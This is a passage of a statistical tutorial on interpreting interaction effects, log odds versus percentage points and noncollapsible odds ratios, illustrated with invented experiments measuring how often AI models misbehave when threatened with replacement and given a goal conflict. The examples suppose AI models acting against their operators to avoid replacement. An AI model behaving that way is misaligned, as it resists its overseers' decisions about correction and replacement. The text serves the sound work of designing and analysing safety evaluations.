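| Both factors raise the rate in every condition | 2% | 8% | 20% | 40% | Yes |
| The threat works only with a goal conflict | 2% | 2% | 20% | 40% | No |
| Crossover | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% | No |

The first row is the original invented experiment. To remove its interaction, give the rates 2%, 8%, 20% and 40% the scores 0, 1, 2 and 3, and join these points with straight lines to score the rates in between. The order is unchanged, but the threat now adds 1 with or without a goal conflict, and the goal conflict adds 2 with or without the threat. The same method works for any 2×2 table in which both factors raise the rate in every condition, because the cell with neither factor is always lowest and the cell with both is always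 highest. (If the two middle rates are equal, the scores are 0, 1, 1 and 2.)

From such a table, a researcher can conclude that the threat increases misbehavior with or without a goal conflict, and that the goal conflict increases it with or without the threat. But the researcher has to choose a scale to claim that one strengthens the other, or that they do not interact, because effects that add up exactly in percentage points do not add up in log odds, except in the symmetric case.

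Some scales are hard to justify. Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, note that taking the cube root of an outcome might remove an interaction but would be a poor basis for interpretation unless the outcome represented a volume. A practical check is to try several plausible scales. Freese did this with the raw search rates in the traffic data, which were 1.95% for women who were not Black, 3.83% for men who were not Black and 7.27% for Black women. With no interaction, the expected rate for Black men would be 9.2% if effects add up in percentage points, 12.2% on the probit scale, 13.6% in log odds and 14.2% if effects multiply the rate. The actual rate was 15.6%, so the interaction is positive on all four scales. In principle, a scale could still remove it, but only a more unusual one. If the actual rate had been 12.2%, the sign of the interaction would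 have depended on which of the four scales Freese used.

In the second row of the table, the rates with and without the threat are equal when there is no goal conflict. The threat's effect is therefore zero without the conflict and positive with it on every scale, so the second difference and the interaction coefficient have the same sign. If the rates really are equal, a researcher can conclude that the goal conflict strengthens the threat's effect.

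It is hard to show that the two rates are equal. Wagenmakers and colleagues call this pattern "borderline nonremovable" because it depends on a null result, and a nonsignificant test is not evidence that an effect is absent. The risk of misreading a null result is greatest near a floor or ceiling. Suppose the second row came from an experiment with 200 runs per cell, and 4 runs misbehaved in each of the first two cells. The 95% confidence interval for the threat's odds ratio without a goal conflict would run from 0.25 to 4.1. This includes 2.67, the odds ratio with a goal conflict, so the threat might multiply the odds equally in both conditions. Even if no run misbehaved in either cell, the true rates could be as high as about 1.5%. The researcher could report that they detected an effect only when there was a goal conflict, but not that the threat has an effect only then.

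The third row shows a crossover. Without a goal conflict, the threat raises the rate from 10% to 20%, and with one it lowers the rate from 40% to 25%. These effects have opposite signs on any scale that preserves the order of the rates, so the second difference (−25 points) and the interaction coefficient (−1.50) must both be negative. A researcher therefore doesn't have to choose between points and log odds to conclude that the threat increases misbehavior in one condition and reduces it in the other. That conclusion does require a separate test of each effect, because a significant second difference does not show that the effects have opposite signs. With 200 runs per cell, the increase here is 2.8 standard errors from zero and the decrease is 3.2.

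Crossovers are easy to miss in a graph. In this example, the two lines don't cross if the horizontal axis shows whether there is a threat, because they run from 10% to 20% and from 40% to 25%. They do cross if it shows whether there is a goal conflict, because they then run from 10% to 40% and from 20% to 25%. An interaction is a crossover if the effect of even one factor reverses direction, so a researcher should check all four first differences.

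Interactions that clearly survive a change of scale may be uncommon. Wagenmakers and colleagues found 66 significant 2×2 interactions in the 2008 volume of the journal *Psychology and Aging*. They classified 4 as nonremovable, 20 as removable and 42 as borderline. They had to judge 31 of the 66 from plots because the articles did not report all the necessary tests. In a separate questionnaire, only 4 of 100 psychology students and faculty members recognized a removable interaction.

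They also suggest matching, a design in which the experimenter adjusts the conditions until they start from about the same rate. In an AI experiment, this could mean varying the seriousness of the harm until an unthreatened AI model misbehaves in 20% of runs both with and without a goal conflict. If the threat then raised the rate to 30% in one condition and 40% in the other, its effect would be larger in the second on every scale. The experiment would avoid the floor, but the conditions would now differ in the seriousness of the harm as well as the goal conflict, so the experimenter could not attribute the difference to the conflict alone.

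Experiments with three or more levels of both factors can reveal an interaction that no change of scale removes, even when neither factor ever reverses direction. The following misbehavior rates use numbers from one of Loftus's examples:

| | No threat | Mild threat | Severe threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| No goal conflict | 10% | 35% | 55% |
| Mild goal conflict | 45% | 50% | 65% |
| Severe goal conflict | 50% | 70% | 90% |

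The rates increase along every row and column, but no scale that preserves their order makes the effects of conflict and threat add up. A severe conflict with a mild threat (70%) scores higher than a mild conflict with a severe threat (65%), and a mild conflict with no threat (45%) scores higher than no conflict with a mild threat (35%). If the effects added up, we could add these two inequalities and cancel the shared terms, so a severe conflict with no threat would have to score higher than no conflict with a severe threat. The actual rates are 50% and 55%, which violates this requirement. Measurement theorists call the requirement double cancellation.

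Loftus's rules apply to true rates, and sampling error can make a removable interaction look like a crossover or a crossover look removable. In *The monotonic linear model*, Dunn and Anderson (2024) argue that these ideas have seen limited use partly because there was no statistical test for whether an interaction is removable, and they present a procedure for testing this.

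## Choosing between percentage points and log odds

In the invented experiment, the threat of replacement raises misbehavior by 14 more percentage points when there is a goal conflict than when there isn't, but it multiplies the odds by a smaller number. Researchers disagree about which of these differences "interaction" should refer to, and the choice can completely change the conclusion. *Stata tip 134* (Dow, Norton and Donahoe, 2019) gives an example in which one variable raises a rate from 5% to 10% in one group and from 10% to 19% in another. The effect in the second group is larger in percentage points (9 against 5) and slightly smaller as a ratio of rates (1.9 against 2.0), but the odds ratio is 2.11 in both groups.

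### The case for percentage points

Mize argues from two premises. The first is that an outcome's natural metric is the one in which researchers measured it. For example, a researcher who analyzes the logarithm of wages usually still wants to know about wages. The second is that the natural metric of a yes/no outcome is its probability. If 40% of men and 60% of women voted, the data contain those proportions, and the odds ratio of 2.25 is calculated from them. Mize concludes that researchers should look for interactions in probabilities, but openly states the second premise as an assumption. The editors of the *American Sociological Review* did not make their 2018 instruction to authors conditional on that assumption, writing instead that "The case is closed."

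A rate, like odds, is a summary that the researcher calculates from many runs, because a single run gives a yes or a no, not a probability. If 40 of the 200 runs in a cell misbehaved, the researcher can report the rate as 40 out of 200 or the odds as 40 misbehaving runs for every 160 that behaved. Buis (2010), in *Stata tip 87*, defends odds by describing them as the expected number of people with an outcome for each person without it.

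In *Testing for interaction via average change in probabilities*, Freese also disagrees with the editors' blanket statement. He objects that Mize's approach can find a significant interaction when the coefficient on the product term is zero. This is a problem only if "interaction" is meant to describe how the two factors work. If a threat causes more extra incidents when there is a goal conflict than when there isn't, that difference in incidents is real even when compression explains all of it.

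Epidemiologists have a better argument for percentage points, which doesn't assume that any metric is natural. VanderWeele and Knol (2014), in *A Tutorial on Interaction*, imagine a drug that raises the cure rate from 2% to 5% in patients with one genotype and from 4% to 9% in patients with another. A hospital with 100 doses would cure three extra patients in the first group or five in the second, so it should treat the second. Choosing by the ratio of cure rates, which is 2.5 in the first group and 2.25 in the second, would favor the wrong group.

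The same conflict appears in real data on lung cancer. The risk was 0.11% for people with neither exposure, 0.67% with asbestos alone, 0.95% with smoking alone and 4.50% with both. Asbestos multiplied the risk by 6.1 among non-smokers and by only 4.7 among smokers. But it added 0.56 percentage points among non-smokers and 3.55 among smokers, so removing asbestos from smokers' homes first would save more lives.

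Whitcomb and Naimi (2023) report that recent work in epidemiology favors the additive scale, partly for this reason, but researchers have been slow to adopt it. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 75 studies in leading epidemiology journals, of which 61% assessed an interaction and only one reported an additive measure. They attribute this mostly to convenience, since standard software for logistic regression prints the multiplicative measure automatically.

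The argument assumes that the researcher wants to prevent as many cases as possible, and that the rates in the study resemble those where the decision will apply. The latter assumption often fails in experiments on AI misbehavior. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no misbehavior in the first versions of their scenarios and had to rework them until some appeared. A second difference depends on the baseline rates, so in such an experiment it partly reflects how hard the experimenters pushed the model to misbehave.

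Percentage points also hide changes near a ceiling. Suppose a threat raises the misbehavior rate from 50% to 60% without a goal conflict and from 95% to 99% with one. The second difference is −6 points (4 minus 10), and it had to be negative because a rate of 95% can rise by at most 5 points. But the threat cut the rate of good behavior by a fifth in the first condition (from 50% to 40%) and by four fifths in the second (from 5% to 1%). The interaction coefficient, which is measured in log odds, is +1.25. A researcher can correctly report that the threat caused fewer extra incidents when there was a goal conflict, but has no basis for saying that the AI model became less sensitive to threats.

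### The case for log odds

Järviniemi and colleagues prefer odds ratios to percentage points because two changes of the same number of points can be very unequal. Increases from 1% to 5% and from 50% to 54% are both 4 points, but they consider the first much more significant, and its odds ratio is 5.2, compared with 1.17 for the second. They also think it is desirable that odds ratios treat changes from 1% to 2%, 5% to 10%, 33% to 50% and 96% to 98% as about equal, since each roughly doubles the odds.

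This is a good argument against relying on percentage points alone, but it does not favor log odds over every other scale. The change from 1% to 5% is also much larger than the change from 50% to 54% when measured as a ratio of rates or on the probit scale. The probit scale, like log odds, treats rates near 0% and rates near 100% symmetrically. The changes from 1% to 2% and from 33% to 50% are about equal in log odds, because each roughly doubles the odds. On the probit scale, the second is 1.6 times as large as the first, so treating them as equal already assumes the logistic curve.

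They also argue from the purpose of their research, which is to infer latent properties of AI models, such as a propensity for self-preservation, and not only to count how often a model misbehaves in a scenario built to provoke it. If a more provocative scenario raises the baseline odds but doesn't change the odds ratio for a threat, the odds ratio describes the AI model better than a difference in percentage points does. Buis similarly writes that multiplicative effects control for differences in baseline odds between social groups.

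Whether odds ratios stay constant when the baseline changes is an empirical question, and medicine offers some evidence that they vary less than differences in percentage points. VanderWeele and Knol cite a review of 125 meta-analyses, in which effects varied significantly between trials in 47% of the meta-analyses when measured as risk differences and in 35% when measured as odds ratios. They caution that the gap may come from differences in statistical power. Because odds ratios still varied in over a third of the meta-analyses, an experimenter cannot assume that an odds ratio from an artificial scenario will hold elsewhere.

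Simonsohn argues on the blog Data Colada that the choice depends on the research question. Suppose a school texts parents when a student misses homework, and a researcher asks whether this helps students with high grades less. If the researcher wants to know how likely students are to get an A, the ceiling matters, because a student who would get an A anyway cannot improve. If grades are only a proxy for how involved students are in the class, the ceiling hides the effect on involvement. Simonsohn recommends using the marginal effect in the first case and the coefficient in the second.

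Greene (2010) objects to testing interactions in probabilities, arguing that such tests are not necessarily informative, and suggests ways to examine the effects without significance tests. In a later summary, quoted in *Interaction term in a non-linear model* (2017), Greene explains that hypothesis tests are about coefficients, whereas effects on the probability are only "implications of the specified and estimated model." On this view, researchers should test the coefficients and then describe what the regression implies about probabilities.

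This objection is persuasive for a regression with many other variables, because the second difference then varies with those variables and a test of its average depends on which runs are in the data. The objection is much weaker for a 2×2 experiment. A researcher can calculate the second difference from the four misbehavior rates, as 40 − 8 − 20 + 2, without fitting a regression. The hypothesis that it is zero concerns only those four rates, so there is no reason not to test it.

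### How the log-odds case depends on the curve

Treating log odds as a measure of an AI model's tendency to misbehave requires an account of how that tendency produces a yes or a no. In the usual account, each scenario factor adds a fixed amount to the tendency, random variation between runs adds some more, and the AI model misbehaves if the total is above a threshold of zero. The distribution of the random variation determines the curve that connects the tendency to the rate of misbehavior. A logistic distribution gives logistic regression, and a normal distribution gives probit regression. One skewed distribution gives log-log regression, a less common method whose curve approaches 0% faster than 100%.

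Here are the results of all three regressions for the invented experiment:

| Curve | Interaction coefficient | Change in the threat's effect when there is a goal conflict | Rate with both factors if there were no interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | −0.47 | 32% smaller | 51.6% |
| Probit | −0.06 | 9% smaller | 42.3% |
| Log-log | +0.13 | 29% larger | 35.4% |

The coefficients are in different units, so the third column is the fairer comparison. A goal conflict makes the threat's effect on the tendency a third smaller, slightly smaller or considerably larger, depending on the curve. None of the three coefficients is significant with 200 runs per cell. But with 4,000 runs per cell and the same rates, the logistic and log-log coefficients would both be significant, with opposite signs.

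All three regressions fit the four rates exactly, so the data cannot show which curve is right. In a larger experiment, a researcher could leave out the product terms and see which curve best predicts the rates in the cells. This would test the curve and the absence of interactions together, so a bad fit could mean that either assumption was wrong.

This is a serious problem for Simonsohn's advice, because the coefficient isolates a "conceptual" interaction only if the researcher has the right curve. Freese accepts this condition in *Model dependence of statistical interactions for binary outcomes*. He writes that researchers who think logistic regression best describes how the outcome depends on the explanatory variables should also think about interactions in log odds, but that those who chose logistic regression for convenience typically do not want their substantive conclusions to depend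 on that choice.

Some interactions pass this test. In the example near the ceiling, where a threat raised the rate from 50% to 60% without the goal conflict and from 95% to 99% with it, all three regressions give a positive interaction coefficient. A researcher could say that the goal conflict strengthens the threat's effect on the tendency without defending one particular curve. The data in the original example do not support a claim in either direction.

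### Puhani's third quantity

A third measure of interaction is the gap between the observed rate with both factors on and the rate expected if the effects added up in log odds:

F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + b₃) − F(b₀ + b₁ + b₂)

In the invented experiment, this quantity is the gap of −11.6 points, with a standard error of about 15 points. Its two terms differ only by b₃, and F always rises as the log odds rise, so the quantity has the same sign as b₃ and is zero when b₃ is zero.

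In *The treatment effect, the cross difference, and the interaction term*, Puhani (2012) argued that this is the correct measure in difference-in-differences studies, which compare a treated and an untreated group before and after treatment. In the 2008 working paper, Puhani also says that Ai and Norton's point about second differences is not relevant to estimating the treatment effect in such studies.

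Suppose an AI company releases a general update for two assistants and gives one of them extra safety training at the same time. The misbehavior rate rises from 2% to 8% for the assistant without the training and from 20% to 40% for the assistant with it. To find out what the training did, the company needs to know what the trained assistant's rate would have been after the update alone, which it never observed.

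If, without the safety training, the update would have added the same number of percentage points to both assistants' misbehavior rates, the second assistant's rate would have reached 26%, so the training raised it by 14 points. If the update would instead have multiplied both assistants' odds of misbehavior by the same number, the second assistant's rate would have reached 51.6%, so the training lowered it by 11.6 points. The company cannot tell from these four rates whether its safety training increased or reduced misbehavior.

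Barkowski (2021), in *Interpretation of nonlinear difference-in-differences*, argues that either number can be the treatment effect, depending on how the two groups would have changed without the treatment. The second difference is correct if they would have changed by the same number of points, and Puhani's quantity is correct if they would have changed equally on the transformed scale, here log odds. Both assumptions can hold at once only in special cases, mainly when the groups start at the same rate or the untreated group does not change. Researchers can look for evidence of which assumption fits in earlier periods. If previous updates moved both assistants by about the same odds ratio but by very different numbers of points, Puhani's quantity is the better choice. Dow and colleagues recommend finding a comparison group with a similar baseline, since the measures then at least agree in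 sign.

A factor experiment is different because the experimenter observes all four cells. The experimenter can remove the threat or the goal conflict from a scenario, but can't remove the product term and leave both factors in place. The expected rate of 51.6% is therefore the prediction of a theory in which the two factors add up in log odds, not the result of any intervention. The gap between the observed rate and that prediction is −11.6 points. This gap is useful to a researcher who has a reason to hold the theory, or who wants to know how badly a regression without the product term could mispredict a cell. It also depends on the curve, and is +4.6 points with log-log regression.

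### Matching the scale to the question

VanderWeele and Knol recommend reporting interactions on both the additive and the multiplicative scale in almost all cases, and Dow and colleagues recommend it unless the researcher has a strong theoretical preference. This is good practice, but readers must still work out which number is relevant to their question. VanderWeele and Knol also note that if both factors affect the outcome, there is always an interaction on at least one scale, so finding one is not interesting in itself. The statistician Andrew Gelman, asked about Ai and Norton's method, replied that no single summary fully describes a nonlinear function and that different summaries suit different contexts.

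**Forecasting incidents.** Forecasting the number of incidents requires rates, but the experiment's percentage points are a poor guide if misbehavior is much rarer in deployment. One option is to apply the experiment's odds ratios to the deployment baseline and convert the results to rates. If the invented experiment's odds ratios hold in deployment, where the rate with neither factor is 0.01%, a million runs of each kind would produce about 100 incidents with neither factor, 426 with the threat, 1,224 with the goal conflict and 3,256 with both. The threat adds 326 incidents without a goal conflict and 2,032 with one, even though the interaction coefficient is still −0.47. These figures are reliable only if the odds ratios carry over.

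Suppose a company can pay someone to remove replacement notices from the inbox before the AI model reads it. At the rates in the invented experiment, this would prevent 20 incidents per 100 runs with a goal conflict and 6 per 100 runs without one. The company should start with the runs that have a goal conflict, even though the odds ratio for the threat is smaller there.

The company can decide where to use the safeguard from the two first differences, which are 6 points in runs without a goal conflict and 20 points in runs with one. The second difference of 14 points adds no information. *On Interaction Effects* (Frondel and Vance, 2012) makes the same point using survey data on driving in Germany. It argues that the size of an interaction effect has little substantive meaning, and that the effects of one variable at particular values of the other are more meaningful and easier to understand.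 The company should also consider how many runs of each kind it has. If it can clean only one group, cleaning all 10,000 runs without a goal conflict would prevent 600 incidents, while cleaning all 1,000 runs with one would prevent 200. If the safeguard costs almost nothing, the company should use it everywhere, unless there is a crossover interaction and the safeguard would increase misbehavior in some runs.

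**Inferring a mechanism.** Log odds are a reasonable place to start when a researcher is asking about a tendency, such as whether a goal conflict makes an AI model more sensitive to threats. The answer is convincing only if the researcher can justify the logistic curve or if other plausible curves give the interaction the same sign.

Percentage points can also provide evidence about mechanisms. VanderWeele and Knol note that additive interaction can sometimes reveal cases in which an outcome occurs with both exposures but not with only one. In the invented experiment, 40% of runs misbehave with both factors on. If we replayed every run under each combination of factors, with the same random draws, at most 8% would misbehave with the threat alone and at most 20% with the goal conflict alone. So at least 12% of runs would misbehave with both factors but not with either one alone (standard error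 about 5 points).

The negative interaction coefficient does not contradict this. If each factor adds a fixed amount to the tendency to misbehave, some runs will cross the threshold only when both factors are present. The 12% is therefore evidence that some misbehavior requires both factors, but not that a goal conflict changes how strongly the AI model responds to a threat.

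## How unmeasured differences between runs shrink logit coefficients

If misbehavior occurs when an AI model's tendency to misbehave crosses a threshold, whether a run crosses it depends on the scenario factors and on everything else that varies between runs. Differences between runs that affect misbehavior but are missing from the regression, such as the wording of the scenario, are called unobserved heterogeneity. In a logistic regression, leaving them out pulls the coefficients toward zero even when the experimenter sets the factors at random, and adding more runs does not correct this. In a linear regression, leaving out a cause that is unrelated to the factors makes the estimates noisier but does not shift them.

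### Two wordings of one scenario

Suppose an experimenter writes two wordings of a scenario, uses each in half of the runs, and adds a threat of replacement to a random half of the runs of each wording. These are the true misbehavior rates:

| | Wording A | Wording B | Both wordings pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 5% | 50% | 27.5% |
| Threat of replacement | 17.4% | 80% | 48.7% |
| Change when the threat is switched on | +12.4 points | +30 points | +21.2 points |
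| Odds ratio for the threat | 4 | 4 | 2.5 |

A researcher who does not record the wording sees only the pooled column. The threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 4 under each wording, but by only 2.5 in the pooled data. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, because these are true rates. Nor can confounding, in which the effect of one cause is mixed up with that of another, because the threat is equally common in both wordings.

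The pooled rise of 21.2 points is the average of 12.4 and 30, so a linear regression estimates the threat's effect at 21.2 points whether or not it includes the wording as a variable. In a logistic regression, including the wording raises the threat's coefficient from 0.917 to 1.386.

### Why averaging changes an odds ratio

Odds ratios are noncollapsible, which means that a pooled odds ratio can differ from the odds ratio shared by every subgroup, even without confounding. Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2021), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain this with a function that turns the rate without a factor into the rate with it. For an odds ratio of 4, the function turns a rate of p into

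4p / (1 + 3p)

The graph of this function is steep near 0% and flattens toward 100%, so averaging before applying it gives a different result from averaging afterward. Averaging first gives 27.5%, which the function turns into 60.3%. But the threat acts on each wording separately, and the average of the two results, 17.4% and 80%, is 48.7%. The odds ratio between 27.5% and 48.7% is only 2.5.

Because the graph bends this way, the pooled odds ratio is closer to 1 than the shared one, unless the threat or the wording has no effect. If the threat instead added a fixed number of points or multiplied the rate by a fixed number, the graph would be a straight line and the order of the two steps would not matter. But as Daniel and colleagues point out, the graph has to bend to keep rates between 0% and 100%, so probit coefficients have the same problem.

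Unmeasured differences can shrink an odds ratio greatly. In an example from Daniel and colleagues, a background variable spreads the log odds evenly over a range of 20, and a treatment multiplies the odds by 10 at every value of that variable, but the odds ratio pooled over all values is about 1.6.

### The latent-variable account

Mood (2010), in *Logistic Regression*, instead explains the shrinkage in terms of an underlying tendency to misbehave, which has no natural unit. If every effect on the tendency doubled, and the random variation doubled too, the same runs would cross the threshold of zero. Logistic regression fixes the unit by setting the variance of the unexplained variation to π²/3, about 3.29, which gives a standard deviation of 1.81. So a coefficient of 1.386 means that the threat shifts the tendency by 0.77 standard deviations of the unexplained variation.

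If the researcher leaves the wording out of the regression, the difference between the wordings becomes part of the unexplained variation. The regression still sets the variance of that variation to 3.29, so each unit is now larger and the same shift gives a smaller coefficient. This cannot happen in a linear regression, where the outcome is in units the researcher has measured.

When the omitted cause is unrelated to the factor, Mood gives this approximation for the coefficient that the researcher will estimate:

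β × √3.29 / √(3.29 + σ²)

Here β is the coefficient in a regression that includes the omitted cause, and σ² is the variance that cause adds to the log odds. The two wordings are 2.94 apart in log odds, so each lies 1.47 from their average and σ² is 2.17. The approximation gives a coefficient of 1.08, or an odds ratio of 2.9, but the correct values are 0.917 and 2.5. The error arises because the approximation accounts for the added unexplained variation but treats its distribution as still logistic, which it is not.

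### How the two accounts fit together

Both accounts describe the same shrinkage, but the averaging account needs only misbehavior rates, not a latent tendency. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, likewise separate worries about a latent variable from worries about other causes of the outcome. They argue that the first worry matters only to researchers who want to study the latent variable itself, and that those researchers should find a better way to measure it.

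*Logistic regression* (Mood 2017) links the accounts without assuming a latent variable. A yes/no result with probability p has variance p(1 − p), and the average of this variance over all runs is what the regression leaves unexplained. A factor's coefficient is roughly its average effect on the rate divided by this unexplained variance.

In the two-wording example, the threat's average effect is 21.2 percentage points whether or not the regression includes the wording. But adding the wording moves the predicted rates closer to 0% or 100% on average, so the unexplained variance falls from 0.2246 to 0.1503. The threat's coefficient should therefore grow by a factor of about 1.49 to produce the same average effect, and it grows by a factor of 1.51.

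Mood's earlier simulations also show how stable the average effect is. In one artificial dataset, adding an unrelated cause to the model raised a variable's coefficient from 0.626 to 1.005, while its average effect on the probability went from 0.143 to 0.142. Only effects averaged over all observations are this stable. The effect for an observation with average values on every variable rose from 0.157 to 0.251. In a second dataset, where the outcome was rarer, this effect fell from 0.076 to 0.044.

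### How large the shrinkage is

A common version of the approximation uses a different constant:

β / √(1 + 0.346σ²)

Mood's formula can be written in the same form, with 1/3.29 = 0.304 in place of 0.346. Both constants come from replacing the logistic curve with a normal curve, which is convenient because averaging a normal curve over normally distributed variation gives a flatter normal curve. The constant 0.304 comes from using a normal curve with the same standard deviation as the logistic distribution, 1.81. A normal curve with a standard deviation of 1.70 follows the logistic curve more closely, and 1/1.70² is 0.346.

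Mood ran 1,000 simulations with 10,000 observations each, in which the true coefficient was 1 and the regression left out an unrelated, normally distributed cause. The results can be used to check both constants:

| Standard deviation of the omitted variation (σ) | Average estimate in the simulations | Prediction with 0.304 | Prediction with 0.346 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

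Both versions predict too little shrinkage here, but 0.346 comes closer.

When misbehavior is rare in every wording, both versions of the formula predict far too much shrinkage. Suppose the rates without a threat are 0.1% and 1%, and the threat again multiplies the odds by 4. The formula with 0.346 predicts a pooled odds ratio of 3.1, but the correct value is 3.96. At such low rates, an odds ratio is almost the same as a ratio of rates, which pooling does not shrink. An experimenter who sees misbehavior in fewer than 1 run in 100 should calculate the pooled rates directly instead of using the formula.

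The shrinkage is also small when the omitted cause has a modest effect. If the two wordings had rates of 20% and 30% without the threat, an odds ratio of 4 for each wording would become 3.9 in the pooled data. Whitcomb and Naimi (2021) object that the usual examples of noncollapsibility rely on unlikely, extreme relationships. The same objection applies to the two-wording example, with its rates of 5% and 50%. The experimenter has to measure how much a change of wording affects a particular AI model.

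### False interactions

Unmeasured variation unrelated to the factors cannot reverse the direction of a factor's effect. According to Mood, it also does not change which variable in a regression has the largest effect. Interaction coefficients are less reliable because each one compares a factor's effect in two conditions, and that effect may shrink more in one condition than in the other.

Write k₀ for √(1 + 0.346σ²) in runs without a goal conflict and k₁ for the same quantity in runs with one. A researcher who leaves out the wording will estimate an interaction coefficient of roughly

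(b₁ + b₃)/k₁ − b₁/k₀

If k₀ and k₁ are equal, the interaction coefficient is b₃/k₀, so it shrinks but keeps its sign. If they differ, it can be far from zero even when b₃ is zero.

In the following example, the wording matters only when there is a goal conflict. Each entry gives the misbehavior rate first without the threat, then with it.

| | Wording A | Wording B | Pooled | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
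| No goal conflict | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 4 |
| Goal conflict | 5% → 17.4% | 50% → 80% | 27.5% → 48.7% | 2.5 |

The threat multiplies the odds by 4 in both wordings, with or without a goal conflict. Yet the interaction coefficient in the pooled data is −0.469, the same as in the original invented experiment. The goal conflict only makes the wording matter, but a researcher might conclude from this coefficient that the conflict makes the AI model less sensitive to threats. The second difference in the pooled data does not have this problem, because its value of −8.8 points is the average of the second differences in the two wordings (−17.6 and 0).

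Unmeasured differences can distort the interaction coefficient even when they vary equally in both conditions, because the formula is only approximate. Suppose the wordings have rates of 5% and 50% without a goal conflict and 50% and 95% with one, which are equally far apart in log odds. If the threat again multiplies the odds by 4 for every wording, its pooled odds ratio is 2.5 without a goal conflict and 3.2 with one. The interaction coefficient is then +0.24, although the formula gives zero.

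### Whether the pooled odds ratio is biased

*Confounding and Collapsibility in Causal Inference* (Greenland, Robins and Pearl, 1999) argues that a pooled odds ratio can be smaller than the odds ratio in every subgroup without being biased, though many researchers call it biased for that reason. In the paper's example, a treatment raises the response rate from 60% to 80% in one half of a population and from 20% to 40% in the other. The odds ratio is 2.67 in each half and 2.25 overall. There is no confounding, so the treatment does multiply the odds in the whole population by 2.25. Readers are misled only if they take 2.25 as the effect within each half.

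Odds ratios of 2.5 and 4 are both correct for the threat of replacement, but they are useful for different purposes. Across a collection of runs split equally between the wordings, the threat multiplies the odds of misbehavior by 2.5, so someone forecasting incidents in that collection should use 2.5. For a given wording, the threat multiplies the odds by 4, which is the relevant figure for studying how the AI model reacts to threats in a particular scenario. The pooled odds ratio also depends on the mix of wordings. It would be 2.95 if wording A made up 90% of the runs and 3.36 if it made up 10%.

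Greenland and colleagues also show that a pooled odds ratio can equal the odds ratio in each subgroup and still be confounded. In a changed version of their example, the treated group is still split evenly between the two types of people, but only 40% of the untreated group belongs to the type with high response rates. The pooled odds ratio is now 2.67, the same as in each subgroup, but the treatment still multiplies the odds in the treated group as a whole by 2.25. An experimenter therefore cannot check that randomization worked by seeing whether the pooled and subgroup odds ratios agree.

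An odds ratio has a definite meaning only together with a list of what the regression holds fixed. The odds ratios of 4 and 2.5 hold different things fixed, so 2.5 is not a diluted version of a real effect of 4. Runs with the same wording may still differ in other ways, such as the order of the emails in the inbox, and adding the order to the regression could raise the odds ratio above 4. Daniel and colleagues note that if the causes of an outcome fully determine it, a regression that included all of them would give an infinite log odds ratio for any factor with an effect.

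Replying to Mood, Buis (2015) argues in *Logistic regression* that this dependence is not a defect. Buis treats a probability as an assessment of how likely an event is, given the available information. More information moves the assessment closer to 0 or 1, which leaves more room for a factor to have an effect, so its measured effect should grow. Buis accepts that comparing coefficients between regressions with different variables is therefore problematic, but sees it as a weakness of average marginal effects that they stay the same when variables are added.

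This argument is more convincing for a single event, such as whether a particular student will enter university, than for an experiment on an AI model. The rates of 5% and 50% are frequencies that anyone can check by running the two prompts again, and 27.5% is the frequency in an equal mix of them. None of these numbers depends on what the researcher knows. The average rise of 21.2 points also describes that mix, so learning which run had which wording should not change it.

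### Measuring the variation with repeated runs

A sociologist usually has only one yes/no observation per person, such as whether they voted in an election. If 27.5% of people vote, each of them may have had a 27.5% chance of voting, or half may have had a 5% chance and half a 50% chance. The variance of the yes/no results is 0.1994 in both cases, so the sociologist cannot tell them apart from the data alone.

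An experimenter can run the same prompt on an AI model hundreds of times, and so can tell whether two wordings have different true rates or the same one. In the two-wording example without the threat, the variance is 0.1488 within wordings and 0.0506 between them. If both wordings had a true rate of 27.5%, estimates from 100 runs each would have a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, so chance could not plausibly produce results of 5% and 50%.

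The experimenter can then give each wording its own scenario intercept, a number that raises or lowers the log odds in all runs with that wording. There are two ways to do this.

- **Fixed intercepts** are ordinary coefficients, one for each wording after the first. They require many runs per wording. In the extreme case of one run with the threat and one without it for each of a large number of wordings, they make the threat's coefficient about twice as large as it should be.
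- **Random intercepts** treat the wordings as a sample from a normal distribution and estimate its standard deviation, which is the σ in the attenuation formula. They require many wordings, since two or three say almost nothing about σ however often the experimenter runs them.

Adding an intercept for each wording makes the standard error larger, which can look like a loss of precision. With 100 runs for each combination of wording and threat, the standard error of the threat's coefficient rises from 0.21 to 0.27. But the coefficient rises proportionally more, from 0.917 to 1.386, so its distance from zero grows from 4.3 to 5.1 standard errors. Daniel and colleagues explain that comparing the two standard errors is meaningless because the two regressions estimate different quantities. A researcher who wants the pooled odds ratio can get it from the regression with intercepts by averaging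 the predicted rates over the wordings and calculating the odds ratio from those averages. In large samples, this estimate is at least as precise as one from a regression that ignores the wording.

Giving each wording its own intercept may not be enough to correct an interaction coefficient. In the example with the false interaction of +0.24, the wordings are equally far apart with and without a goal conflict, and adding the intercepts brings the coefficient to zero. In the example with −0.469, the wording matters only when there is a goal conflict, and adding the intercepts changes the coefficient to −0.51. The interaction between threat and goal conflict disappears in that example only if the experimenter also includes the product of wording and goal conflict. Estimating that product requires running each wording both with and without the goal conflict, so an experimenter who writes a different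 set of wordings for each condition cannot make this correction.

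## Comparing coefficients between AI models and between regressions

Unmeasured differences between runs shrink a factor's logit coefficient by an amount that depends on the AI model and on which variables the regression includes. Mood warned sociologists that this undermines two common comparisons. The first is between groups, such as concluding that AI model A is more sensitive to a threat of replacement than AI model B because the threat's coefficient is larger for A. The second is between regressions fitted to the same runs, such as adding a variable and treating the change in the threat's coefficient as the part of the threat's effect that the new variable explains.

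### Two AI models that respond equally to a threat

A false interaction like the one between a threat and a goal conflict can also appear when experimenters compare AI models. Suppose they test two models on two wordings of a scenario, use each wording in half of the runs, and find the same rates as in that example. Each entry gives the true misbehavior rate without a threat of replacement, then with it.

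| | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Pooled | Pooled odds ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI model A | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 20% → 50% | 4 | 1.39 |
| AI model B | 5% → 17.4% | 50% → 80% | 27.5% → 48.7% | 2.5 | 0.92 |

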